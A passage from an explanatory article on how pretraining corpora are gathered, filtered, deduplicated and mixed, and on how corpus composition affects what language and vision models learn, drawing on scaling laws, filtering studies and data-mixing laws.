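# Scraped and designed pretraining data: how the make-up of a corpus shapes what large models learn and generalise

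## Three ways to build a training corpus

Large AI models learn in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a neural network learns to predict a very large collection of text, images or measurements, known as the pretraining corpus. Later stages teach the network to follow instructions, write working code or behave as an assistant. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that these later techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, prediction. The contents of the corpus therefore matter a great deal. Developers can fill it with whatever exists, select from what exists, or decide first which kinds of variation the model should handle and then collect or make examples of each.

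### Prediction, loss and scale

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains how these predictions are scored. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives ten. The loss is the average surprisal over all the tokens, and lower is better. A computer using the model to store the text would need about as many bits as the total surprisal, so a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well.

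A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, which is normally held out from training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models on one fixed held-out set drawn from OpenAI's own code and found loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The same models may have improved at a different rate on other text, such as recipes or court judgments. Pretraining loss is a fairly clean measure of what a model learned from its corpus because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning.

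Loss falls in a regular way as models and corpora grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results with a formula, now the best-known scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because human writing is not fully predictable. The term with N is the added loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the added loss from training on a limited sample. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are roughly E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B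 = 2,085 and β = 0.37 (loss is in natural-logarithm units, so E is about 2.6 bits per token).

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a minimum loss of 1.82, plus about 0.08 for the model's limited size and slightly less than 0.08 for its limited data. Doubling the data reduces the data term by about 22 per cent, which lowers the total loss by less than 0.02. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget.

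D is the number of tokens, and the formula has no term for what they are about. The floor E depends on the distribution of text that the corpus samples, so a different corpus has a different floor and probably different constants. A developer can keep reducing loss along this curve and still end up with a model that does badly on kinds of text the corpus hardly contained.

### Thirty-two kinds of picture

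A small example makes the difference between amount and composition easier to see. Suppose somebody wants a model to name the shape and colour of a drawn figure, with four shapes and eight colours. Shape and colour are the factors of variation, the respects in which the examples differ. Four times eight gives 32 combinations, or cells. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, test vision models on grids of this sort. A scraped set of one million pictures might fill the grid as follows (the counts are fictitious):

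| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Blue | Purple | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 300,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Triangle | 120,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Circle | 0 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 90,000 |

Every shape and every colour appears in the training data, but half of their combinations do not. Coverage, the share of the chosen space that appears in the training data, is therefore 100 per cent for single values and 50 per cent for combinations. Density, the number of examples for each covered case, averages 62,500 but ranges from 5,000 for black hearts to 300,000 for red hearts.

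Suppose somebody draws 100 pictures for each of the 32 combinations. That makes 3,200 pictures, about a third of one per cent the size of the scraped set.

A green heart is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model trained on the scraped million, meaning that it differs from the training data in a specified respect, here the pairing of colour and shape. A green hexagon would instead be OOD in shape for both sets, and a heart in coloured wool might be OOD in texture, which the grid does not include as a factor. It is often unclear what counts as in-distribution for a general web corpus. Nguyen (2026), in *Data as Foundation*, avoids this problem by measuring how much a model's accuracy drops between two related tests, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object.

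### Gathering, selecting, specifying

The million pictures are a scraped corpus, meaning that somebody gathered them because they were available and did little more than basic cleaning. For text, the usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put it at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, growing by three to five billion each month. How much of each kind of material a scraped corpus contains depends on how much of it people happened to publish.

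Adding more sources changes those proportions but does not necessarily improve them. Nguyen trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, on 15 million pairs from the photo site Flickr, on 15 million from a web-crawled dataset called LAION, and on an even mixture of the two. On tests with sketches and artistic renderings, the model trained on the mixture was less robust than the one trained on the stronger source alone and more robust than the one trained on the weaker source alone. The result was the same when the mixture included all 30 million pairs.

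A curated corpus starts with the same gathered material, which its builders then filter, deduplicate and reweight. Albalak and colleagues describe much of this work as assigning a whole number to each document, where zero drops the document, one keeps it, and anything higher repeats it. Filtering uses only zeros and ones, while mixing allows larger numbers and usually gives the same number to a whole category, such as all books. Builders can select documents to match a target, for example by keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia, or to diversify the corpus, by removing near-copies so that the remaining documents are spread more evenly. Some pipelines discard up to 99 per cent of a crawl, according to Nguyen.

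In the picture example, a curator might cap every cell at 5,000. That leaves 80,000 pictures spread evenly across the filled cells, so red hearts no longer dominate. The 16 empty cells, including green hearts, stay empty because weighting can't add pictures that the corpus doesn't contain.

Filling those cells takes a designed corpus, which starts with a specification. Its builders write down the factors and their values, decide which combinations matter, and then photograph, measure, commission or generate examples of each. The written list makes missing combinations easy to see. Nobody looking through a million scraped pictures would notice the missing green hearts without having already thought of them.

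Corpora in actual use mix these practices. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models trained on data from a shared pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens, which includes web pages, code, curated educational material, academic text and synthetic data (text produced by a model or program). The developers first filtered strictly and set the proportions by hand. They found that this repeated the best subsets too often and divided the budget poorly between sources, so they loosened the web filter to keep more variety and used an automated procedure to set the proportions. The synthetic part of such a corpus counts as designed only if someone specified a space for it to cover, and much generated text is produced without such a specification.

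Public corpora show a gradual shift from gathering data towards specifying it, with considerable overlap. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) starts in 2019 with OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. That same year, Google researchers built C4 by applying simple cleaning rules to a month of Common Crawl. The Pile, released by the research collective EleutherAI at the end of 2020, combined 22 sources, from scientific papers to computer code, and gave some of them extra weight. LAION did something similar for images. Its LAION-5B dataset holds five billion image-caption pairs from a crawl of roughly 50 billion images, and its makers used CLIP to discard pairs whose caption did not fit the picture. By the definitions here, LAION-5B is curated, though people often call it scraped. Textbook-style corpora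 came in 2023. Microsoft researchers had a model write children's stories around randomly drawn words and plot features for TinyStories, and textbook passages and exercises for the small programming model phi-1. TinyStories is closer than phi-1's corpus to the grid of shapes and colours, since its makers chose a vocabulary and a set of features and then sampled combinations.

### The case for design

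Models interpolate better than they extrapolate. A curve through measurements taken between 0 and 100 degrees predicts the value at 50 degrees more reliably than the value at 300, and neural networks behave similarly, though less neatly. According to Albalak and colleagues, a model generally does well on new data from regions where its training data were dense, and can struggle outside them. A designer who fills all 32 cells replaces a hard problem, handling a pairing absent from the training data, with the easier one of handling a new example of a pairing already in it.

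Scraped data also reflects people's reasons for recording it. People post red hearts in February, hospitals hold results for the tests that doctors had a reason to order, and chemists tend to publish the reactions that worked. A case may be missing only because nobody had a motive to record it, and the model's users may still ask about it. More scraping does not correct this, because the next million pictures come from people with the same motives and will probably include another 300,000 red hearts.

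The model learns very little from those extra hearts. The scaling law already implies that each doubling of data helps less than the last, and that is in the favourable case where the test resembles the training text. When the test consists of combinations missing from training, more data can add almost nothing. Uselis and colleagues gave image models four times as many pictures of the same few pairings, and accuracy on new pairings still fell short by 60 to 80 per cent. Web corpora can have similar gaps despite their size. When the same researchers tabulated which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million captioned images, most of the table was blank, even for common words.

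There is also good evidence that working on data is worthwhile. Patel and Han paired model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public corpora from each of those years, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. But the earliest and latest corpora both came from the web. The later ones had wider scrapes and better filters, and none of the gain came from specifying a space and filling it, so the result supports designed data only indirectly.

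### The case against

Nobody can list all the factors that matter in language. Topic, dialect, period, formality and perhaps the writer's purpose are easy to name. Irony, what the writer assumes the reader already knows, and whether the third paragraph depends on a definition in the first are less obvious, and many other regularities have no name. Even ten named factors with ten values each make ten billion combinations, and a hundred documents for each combination would come to a trillion documents. A designer has to leave out most of this variation, and has to choose what to omit before knowing what the model will need.

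Coverage is always measured against a list that someone chose. The 3,200 designed pictures score 100 per cent, but if the designer drew them all at one size on a white background, a model trained on them may fail on a red heart printed on a crumpled paper bag. The million scraped pictures probably include paper bags, and they also include cakes, tattoos, neon signs and bad photocopies, which no one had to think of in advance. This objection is weaker where the factors are few and well understood, as with the chemical elements, and most serious for general-purpose language models.

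Broad data collected without a plan has also worked well. No one specified the situations that GPT-2 or CLIP had to master, and Nguyen credits both with showing that training on huge web crawls could produce remarkable generalisation. Human judgement about what belongs in a corpus has sometimes been wrong. In Nguyen's comparison of six image-caption sources, carefully curated ones such as Wikipedia did not reliably beat sources with minimal filtering. Later work in the same thesis translated non-English captions that popular filters tended to discard and put them back into training. The resulting models did better even on standard English-language image tests, although someone designing a corpus for those tests would have had no obvious reason to include the captions.

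Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully chosen data because it has little capacity, while a very large one can take in nearly everything and learn to separate useful data from noise during training. Frontier models also train on up to 100 times more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so a corpus cut down to its best parts would have to be repeated dozens of times to last the run. Patel and Han did not test their argument about large models, since their experiments used only small ones, and they left open whether synthetic data can enlarge a corpus without harming the model.

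## How a web crawl is filtered, and what the filters remove

Most curated text corpora start from Common Crawl and go through roughly the same filtering steps. Software extracts plain text from each page. A language identifier and a set of simple rules discard much of that text, and another program removes duplicates. A classifier then scores the remainder for quality, and a final search removes pages containing answers to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

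A page on an angling club's website might have a navigation menu, a tide table, three paragraphs of advice on bait and a long string of comments, some in dialect. Each filtering step can remove part or all of the page.

### From web page to plain text

Common Crawl stores pages as HTML, the code that browsers turn into a visible page, so an extractor has to separate the main text from menus, advertisements and styling instructions. The largest open corpora use extractors made of hand-written rules. One of these, jusText, splits the page into blocks and keeps those that look like running prose. Another, trafilatura, also tries to keep lists, tables and comments, while resiliparse applies simpler rules and runs faster. Corpus builders usually picked one extractor and applied it to the whole crawl, because models trained on the different outputs got similar scores.

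The three extractors led to similar benchmark scores but often kept different pages. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three over the same crawl and put each output through the same later filters. Of the pages that survived under at least one extractor, 61 per cent survived under only one. Pooling the surviving pages, with a slightly looser quality threshold for two of the extractors, produced up to 71 per cent more tokens than resiliparse alone, and benchmark scores held steady. Some of the extra pages were near-copies of each other, but the gain was still as high as 58 per cent after another round of deduplication.

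Tables are at particular risk when text is extracted from web pages. The extractor jusText generally deletes them, trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of cells, and resiliparse can run columns together. Li and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters on a mixture in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then tested them with questions about tables from Wikipedia. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9 per cent, against 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. A model trained without the extra table pages scored 1.1, so jusText had removed nearly everything in those pages that helped a model answer the questions.

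The extracted text then goes to a language identifier, a small classifier that estimates how likely a page is to be in each language it covers. Builders of an English corpus drop pages whose probability of being English falls below some threshold. The bait advice passes easily, but a page of mostly dialect comments might not. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), identification is unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online. The review describes a similar problem with perplexity filters, which drop text that a small reference model predicts badly. If the reference model has seen only a narrow corpus, good writing in an unfamiliar style scores poorly, as noise does.

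### Rules and duplicates

Simple rules remove pages that are too short, contain too many symbols or repeat the same lines. Each rule mostly keeps or drops a whole page, so a page of useful advice on fishing bait could be dropped because forty comments below it read "nice one". *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to label 5,000 pages and compared the labels with the rules behind three well-known corpora. Depending on the rule, the model labelled 31 to 65 per cent of the dropped pages as worth keeping. The labels are only another judgement of quality, but the disagreement is large for rules meant to remove obvious rubbish.

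The rules also remove most of the text. From a pool of 17.7 billion tokens, the rules used for C4 kept 5.1 billion, those for FineWeb (a large web corpus released in 2024) kept 5.2 billion, and those for the earlier RefinedWeb corpus kept 7.0 billion. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues describe building a corpus at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They switched the rules off for pages that a quality classifier rated highly, and report that this produced more high-quality tokens without hurting accuracy.

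The next step is to find duplicates, since a dozen other clubs may have copied the advice on bait. Exact copies are easy to find. MinHash is a common method for finding near-copies. A program breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so the program uses a hash function to turn each run into an effectively random number and stores only the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, because the smallest number across both is equally likely to come from any of their distinct runs, and both documents have that number as their smallest only if they share the run.

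A match on one such number is weak evidence that two documents are similar, so the program repeats the process with, for example, 112 hash functions and divides the results into 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as possible duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 92 per cent when s is 0.8 and 5 per cent when s is 0.5. The method takes little compute and is usually right, but two versions of a tide table that differ in one corrected figure may count as duplicates, and the program can keep the uncorrected version.

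Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, starts its pipeline with 152 public datasets, which contain 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens (Held 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Many of these datasets come from the same crawls. Deduplication removes 2.33 billion documents, about 12 per cent of the total, but only about 8 per cent of the tokens, so the duplicates are shorter than average.

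### Learning quality from examples

Rules can't easily distinguish good advice from bad, so most pipelines now use a classifier. The best-known example comes from DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), an open testbed for comparing ways of filtering a crawl. DCLM trained a fastText classifier to separate positive examples from ordinary web pages, then kept the highest-scoring tenth of the crawl. FastText is a very simple program that learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each word and short phrase, averages the vectors over a document, and turns the average into a probability.

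The fastText classifier was trained on examples, without a definition of quality. The positive examples were answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum, and OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions with answers. A page therefore scores well if its vocabulary resembles that of a clear answer to a question, which may favour a page of advice on bait but doesn't raise the score of a tide table.

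Choosing those examples was therefore a design decision, and it had a large effect on the trained model. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team at Apple ranked one crawl by its resemblance to various kinds of text and trained a model on each selection. The model trained on unfiltered text averaged 56.0 across ten benchmarks. Selecting pages that resembled Wikipedia gave 55.9, selecting pages that resembled computer code from GitHub gave 52.3, and using DCLM's question-and-answer examples gave 60.2. Few people would have guessed that encyclopaedia articles make a worse template than forum answers. DCLM's builders found this by trying candidate examples one after another and checking the resulting models against benchmarks.

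FineWeb-Edu instead defines quality as educational value. Its builders had a language model rate a sample of FineWeb pages from 0 to 5, then trained a classifier to reproduce the ratings. Su and colleagues combined several classifiers for Nemotron-CC because each favours different pages, so together they select a larger and more varied set. The pipeline described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* sorts pages into 20 quality buckets instead of making a single cut, and a language model then writes new versions of the best pages.

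Filters that work equally well can keep quite different pages, so a web crawl evidently contains no single set of good documents that every sensible filter will find. The Apple team compared documents selected by DCLM's filter with those selected by one of its own. The two selections shared only 32 per cent of their documents, but the models trained on them had nearly identical scores.

The last step in the list, removing documents that overlap with benchmarks, helps keep test scores valid but does little for the model. If a corpus contains the answers to a benchmark, a high score may reflect memorisation. Marin's pipeline drops any document that shares a run of 13 words with a benchmark, a total of 13.7 billion tokens, or about 0.05 per cent. This method also removes some pages that only quote the same passage as a test, and it misses reworded answers, which matters for corpora with a lot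 of machine-rewritten text. In the Apple team's experiments, removing overlapping documents changed the average score by only 0.2 points.

### Writing the criteria down

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both the extractor and the filters with a language model that follows a plain-language specification of useful training data. The model reads the raw HTML of each page and either turns it into training text or discards it.

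This approach produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's from the same pool of Common Crawl pages. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on each corpus and measured their bits per byte on two suites of tests. Bits per byte is the total surprisal of a text divided by its length in bytes, so it can be compared between models that use different tokens, and lower values mean better predictions. Models trained on the new corpus had values up to 12.9 per cent lower than those trained on the two older ones, and did better than both on each suite.

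Running a large model over the whole web would take a great deal of computing power, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to copy its decisions. They are fastText, a transformer with 26 million parameters, and a 68-million-parameter version of BERT (a model that reads text without writing it). The cascade's decisions to keep or discard a page matched the large model's 94.6 per cent of the time. For the two larger test models, the best bits per byte fell by a further 5.3 to 9.1 per cent, so using the cascade did no apparent harm. Liang used it to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

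Yu and colleagues also replaced the hand-written rules, using a model with 600 million parameters. The model first removes menus and other clutter, then either keeps the page, deletes it, cuts noisy lines or rewrites it. On the angling page, it could delete the worst comments and keep the bait advice. Models trained on the result scored 3.8 to 4.7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than those trained on the best competing corpus at each size.

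A written specification has an advantage over a set of positive examples because people can read it, argue about it and change it, for example by adding a sentence that asks for tide tables. But Liang's specification only describes what makes a single page acceptable, so a filter that follows it can approve ten million pages about sea fishing without revealing that the collection has none about rivers.

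### What better filtering has been worth

These improvements contributed to the 12.0-fold gain that Patel and Han measured from data, compared with a 3.7-fold gain from better models. The two gains were largely independent. The sum of a fixed effect for the corpus and a fixed effect for the model recipe explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so a better corpus helped about as much with an old recipe as with a new one.

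The experiment was small, however. Its largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications of training), while Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³, some 60,000 times as many. Patel and Han also point out that much model research in those years aimed to make very large runs possible, a benefit that small runs can't show.

Patel and Han compared test scores rather than loss because the training corpora differed. The scores came mostly from multiple-choice questions, and curators had spent years adjusting their filters to raise scores on this sort of test. Part of the 12-fold gain may therefore be specific to multiple-choice questions, and the gain may be smaller for abilities that nobody was measuring.

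### Selecting text that resembles the tests

The Apple team examined this problem by openly targeting benchmarks. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), converts ten million web documents and thousands of benchmark questions into vectors, placing similar texts close together. It ranks the documents by their similarity to each question, then scores each document by its best rank. The team then trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top-scoring tenth and applies it to the whole crawl. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, not from the questions later used for evaluation.

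On the ten targeted benchmarks, a model trained on DCLM's crawl filtered with BETR needed 55 per cent as much computation to reach the same score as a model trained with DCLM's own filter. When BETR targeted a single benchmark, the resulting model specialised in that benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three tests. HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, MMLU contains four-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

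| Pages selected to resemble | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 |

All four models had the same design and were trained on pages from the same crawl. The one trained on pages resembling HellaSwag scored little above the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU.

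Targeting all ten benchmarks together avoids the worst of this, but ten are still too few. In a longer training run, the model trained on data selected for all ten averaged 66.5 on them, against 64.8 for DCLM's filter, but 44.2 against 46.3 on 39 other benchmarks. When the developers targeted the 39 instead, the model scored 46.4 on those and 65.0 on the original ten, slightly above DCLM on both. Going from one target to five made no difference to held-out scores, but they rose steadily as more targets were added. This is some evidence that deliberately choosing a wide range of targets also improves a model on tests outside the list. However, it only covers selecting existing pages, and abilities that already had a benchmark.

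### Why large runs need looser filters

The right amount of filtering also depends on how much computation is available. BETR's developers kept the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 per cent of tokens, trained models of many sizes, and fitted a curve to the best choice:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of FLOPs. The formula gives 4 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOPs and about 22 per cent at 10²³. Since 16 to the power 0.25 is 2, sixteen times as much computation doubles the share worth keeping. This supports Patel and Han's suggestion that large models can use text that would only hinder small ones. The share rose much more gradually when the developers kept the model the same size and trained it for longer.

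None of those runs repeated any text, but long runs on strictly filtered corpora have to, which is another reason to loosen the filter. The top tenth of Nemotron-CC contains about 630 billion tokens, so a 15-trillion-token run, as long as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1, would go through it 24 times. Su and colleagues criticise FineWeb-Edu and DCLM for this reason, because both discard about 90 per cent of their data. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from Nemotron-CC. It beat the Llama 3.1 model of the same size by 5 points on MMLU, but by an average of only half a point across ten tasks.

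Yu and colleagues' results show more clearly how a small corpus hurts a model. Their scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect result. With a model of 400 million parameters, text filtered with C4's rules scored slightly higher than raw text, at 0.137 against 0.133. With 2.8 billion parameters and a longer run, the model trained on the C4 text made eleven passes through it and scored 0.241, while the model trained on raw text made about three passes and scored 0.280. Repetition can't fully explain the difference, because text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules was repeated eight times in the longer run and scored 0.301, so it also matters which pages the rules drop.

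Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out conditions under which discarding data helps. In their mathematical model, each example is a random point whose true label depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls. The training labels come from an imperfect source, and an imperfect judge decides which examples to keep. The source and the judge each have their own boundary, and the quality of each, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between its boundary and the true one. Each labels a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of points wrongly, which is none when ρ is 1 and a third when ρ is 0.5.

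Using all the data gave the lowest error unless examples were both plentiful and accurately labelled. In that case, keeping only the hard examples, those close to the judge's decision boundary, worked better. When labels were poor and some data had to be removed, keeping the easy examples worked best, provided the judge was reliable.

Dohmatob and colleagues use this to explain conflicting results from training language models on competition mathematics. Training on a thousand carefully selected examples gave an average score of 56.7 per cent, compared with 50.2 per cent for 114,000 examples. On the hardest questions, a thousand examples gave 28.4 per cent and a million gave 64.9. The base model was already good at most of the problems, so a few difficult examples were enough to refine it, but it was weak on the hardest ones and needed many more examples to improve. These results come from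 later training, and the theory covers only simple linear classifiers, so it applies to web corpora only by analogy. The analogy fits the BETR results, because a short run has far more text available than it can use, unlike a very long run.

### Whose writing disappears

A looser filter also keeps more writing by people whom strict filters tend to exclude. *AboutMe* (2024), an early attempt to measure that exclusion, used website owners' descriptions of themselves to compare how filters treated sites on different topics and from different places. In that comparison, some quality classifiers worked much like topic filters, and language identifiers missed some English from particular parts of the world.

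In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. An automatic detector found it in 0.18 per cent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, 0.03 per cent in FineWeb and 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu. Selecting for educational value therefore appears to have cut the share about thirtyfold from its level in FineWeb. The researchers also tested 16 filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language, particularly in social media posts and song lyrics.

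Three native speakers checked a sample of the detector's results from C4 and found identifiable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. A good filter should remove those, so some of the drop between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu may come from ordinary cleaning.

The effect of C4's block list is easier to isolate, because the corpus exists in versions with and without it. The list drops any page that contains a banned word. It removed about 8 per cent of all documents, but 37 per cent of those the detector had marked as African American Language. It also changed the mix of dialect features in the remaining text. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most common feature before the list was applied and much less common afterwards.

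A filter tuned to raise scores on ordinary benchmarks can remove nearly all of the dialect without a visible drop in those scores, so curators have little reason to notice the loss. Deas and colleagues point out that these benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which contain very little of the dialect.

Developers who want their corpus to include dialects can make that a requirement from the start. *Jais 2* (2026) introduces a family of Arabic language models, for which the developers assembled more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic, including Modern Standard Arabic, regional dialects and Arabizi (Arabic typed in Latin letters). The models scored highest among the open models the developers tested on two Arabic benchmarks. The developers had also changed the vocabulary, architecture and later training, so those scores do not isolate the effect of including the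 dialects.

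## How the proportions of a data mixture are chosen

After filtering, the developer decides what share of the training data each kind of text will make up. These shares are called mixture weights. A training run uses a fixed number of tokens, so a larger share of code means less of everything else. Developers used to set the weights mostly by hand. Many now train dozens or hundreds of small models on different mixtures and use the results to predict a good mixture for the large model.

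### Domains and simple rules

A domain is any part of the corpus that has its own weight. The obvious domains for The Pile are its 22 sources. A corpus made entirely from Common Crawl has only one source, so *Organize the Web* (2025) divides web pages by topic and by format instead.

The simplest rule gives each domain a share proportional to its size, its natural proportion. Uniform sampling gives every domain the same share. Temperature sampling, which is common in multilingual models, falls between the two. If a domain has natural proportion p_i, its new share is

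p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Setting the sampling temperature T to 1 keeps the natural proportions, and a very large T makes the shares almost equal. If a corpus is 99 per cent English and 1 per cent Welsh, Welsh gets about 4 per cent of the training tokens when T is 1.43 and about 20 per cent when T is 3.33. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists several well-known multilingual models that used one of these values. Such rules need almost no computation and remain the usual baselines, although according to the survey learned weights generally do better.

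### Fitting a law to small runs

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure that many current methods share. They used a version of it to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models. A developer first divides the corpus into domains and chooses a set of trial mixtures that combine them in different proportions. For each mixture, the developer trains a proxy model, which is small enough to train many times, and measures its loss on a target such as held-out text or the correct answers to benchmark questions. The target must be the same for every proxy, because training losses on different mixtures are not comparable. The developer then fits a function that predicts the target loss from the proportions, finds the proportions with the lowest predicted loss, and trains the large model on that mixture.

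For the function, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed an exponential:

L_i(r) = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j)

L_i is the loss on domain i, and r_j is the share of domain j in the training mixture. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that no choice of mixture can remove, and k_i scales the rest. Each t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i, and a more negative value means that it helps more.

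Ye and colleagues found this form by training models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on mixtures of GitHub code and web pages. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on each domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as the domain's share rose. They rejected a power law, the usual shape in scaling research, because it predicts an infinite loss on any domain with a share of zero. Real models still predict text from such a domain fairly well because they learn from other domains.

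The researchers then added books as a third domain, fitted the law to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error in the predicted GitHub loss was 0.037, compared with 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the observed range. To predict losses for larger models, they used ordinary scaling laws to extrapolate each trial mixture's loss, first to longer training and then to a larger model, and fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture they chose did about as well as one trained on the default mixture for 48 per cent more steps.

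### The best mixture depends on the target

Suppose a corpus has two domains and the first makes up a share r of the training mixture. Small runs have produced these (fictitious) laws:

L₁ = 2.0 + exp(−2r)

L₂ = 1.5 + exp(−3(1 − r))

If both domains matter equally, the developer wants the lowest value of L₁ + L₂. At that point, a tiny increase in r lowers the first loss by exactly as much as it raises the second:

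2 exp(−2r) = 3 exp(−3(1 − r))

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives 5r − 3 = ln(2/3), so r is about 0.52. If the first domain matters three times as much as the second, the left-hand side of the original equation triples. This gives 5r − 3 = ln 2, so r is about 0.74.

| Importance of first domain to second | Best share for the first | Loss on the first | Loss on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second matters | 0 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
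| 1 to 1 | 0.52 | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.74 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| Only the first matters | 1 | 2.14 | 2.50 |

Each row is optimal for its own target. Going from the second row to the third lowers one loss by 0.13 and raises the other by 0.22. The two laws don't determine whether that is a good exchange, so someone has to decide how much each domain matters before any mixture can be called optimal.

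Published weights have the same limitation. *Chameleon* (2025) trained a model on SlimPajama using weights that Ye and colleagues had optimised for a different corpus, The Pile. Ye and colleagues' weights gave better perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) than Chameleon's own on scientific papers (7.55 against 8.31) and slightly better on code. They did worse on books (45.06 against 39.23) and on both kinds of web text.

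### RegMix, DoReMi and the additive law

*RegMix* (2024) follows the same procedure without assuming an exponential. It sampled 512 random mixtures of 17 domains from The Pile and trained a proxy model on a billion tokens of each. It then fitted a large set of decision trees to the results, used them to score a big pool of simulated mixtures, and picked the best. Decision trees can fit almost any curve, but they need many examples. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared several kinds of function and found that the exponential law fitted best once there were about 75 proxy runs for 24 domains, while the trees still fitted poorly after 118 runs.

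*DoReMi* (2023) needs only two small runs. The first trains a reference model on equal shares of every domain. During the second, the weights change as training proceeds:

new p_j ∝ p_j exp(η · max(L_j − L_j,ref, 0))

Here p_j is the weight of domain j, L_j the second model's current loss on it, L_j,ref the reference model's loss on it, and η the size of each adjustment. A domain gains weight while the second model predicts it worse than the reference model did. The average of the weights over the run becomes the mixture for the large model. DoReMi tries to reduce the worst shortfall in any domain, whereas Ye and colleagues minimised a total loss.

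Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added the mixture to the Chinchilla formula. Their additive law is

L = E + 1/(Σ_i C_i h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

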